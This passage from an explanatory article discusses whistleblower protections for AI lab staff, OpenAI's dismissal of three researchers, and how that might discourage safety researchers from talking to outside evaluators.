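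A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. As introduced, it would cover employees and contractors whatever their job, and would protect reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law. An employee who won could get their job back and double back pay. But the bill protects only reports made inside the company, to regulators or to Congress, so contact with an independent evaluator would still depend on the employer's permission.

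A reasonable argument for leaving that choice to employers is that frontier labs hold secrets that could help people break into computers or build weapons, so a legal right to share them with any group that calls itself an evaluator would be dangerous. A narrower right to talk to evaluators the company has already given access would avoid most of this problem, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill creates one.

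### How a dismissal can silence colleagues

OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company in its position wants employees to be afraid of leaking a model's weaknesses. But colleagues can't see the evidence from an internal investigation, so they may conclude from what the dismissed people worked on that the work itself is a risk to their careers.

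The dismissals could lead safety researchers to write to outside evaluators much less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher sends 20 messages a year and thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them fired. They would put their yearly risk at about 2%. If the dismissals raise their estimate to 1 in 100 per message, the yearly risk rises to about 18%, and they would have to cut back to two messages a year to return it to 2%. They might do this even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals and hadn't changed its rules.

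OpenAI could reduce this effect without publishing personnel files by telling staff exactly which kinds of disclosure had broken the rules. Careful researchers would then know what to avoid and could carry on with everything else. The letter included a similar request, for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The three researchers say that colleagues were already afraid to speak. They know those colleagues well, but they also have an interest in the claim. Comparing behaviour before and after October would give better evidence. OpenAI could publish how many concerns employees raised each month and how many of those employees gave their names, or let an outside body run an anonymous survey. Evaluators could record how many employees agreed to talk to them and how long they took to answer. If employees who work with outsiders became less willing to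 speak, and the change was greater than among other staff, that would suggest that the dismissals were responsible. The comparison would still be imperfect, because OpenAI tightened its security in the same months, and stricter rules also slow people down.

Some employees kept talking after the dismissals, and less than eight weeks later Mills published anonymous accounts of debates inside OpenAI. People might ask for anonymity even if they had not heard what happened to Korbak. If the dismissals had a chilling effect, it would probably be greatest among researchers who used to give their names and deal with outsiders as part of their work. Apollo Research and Transluce may be the first to notice, since both have the right to report publicly on what limited their assessments.
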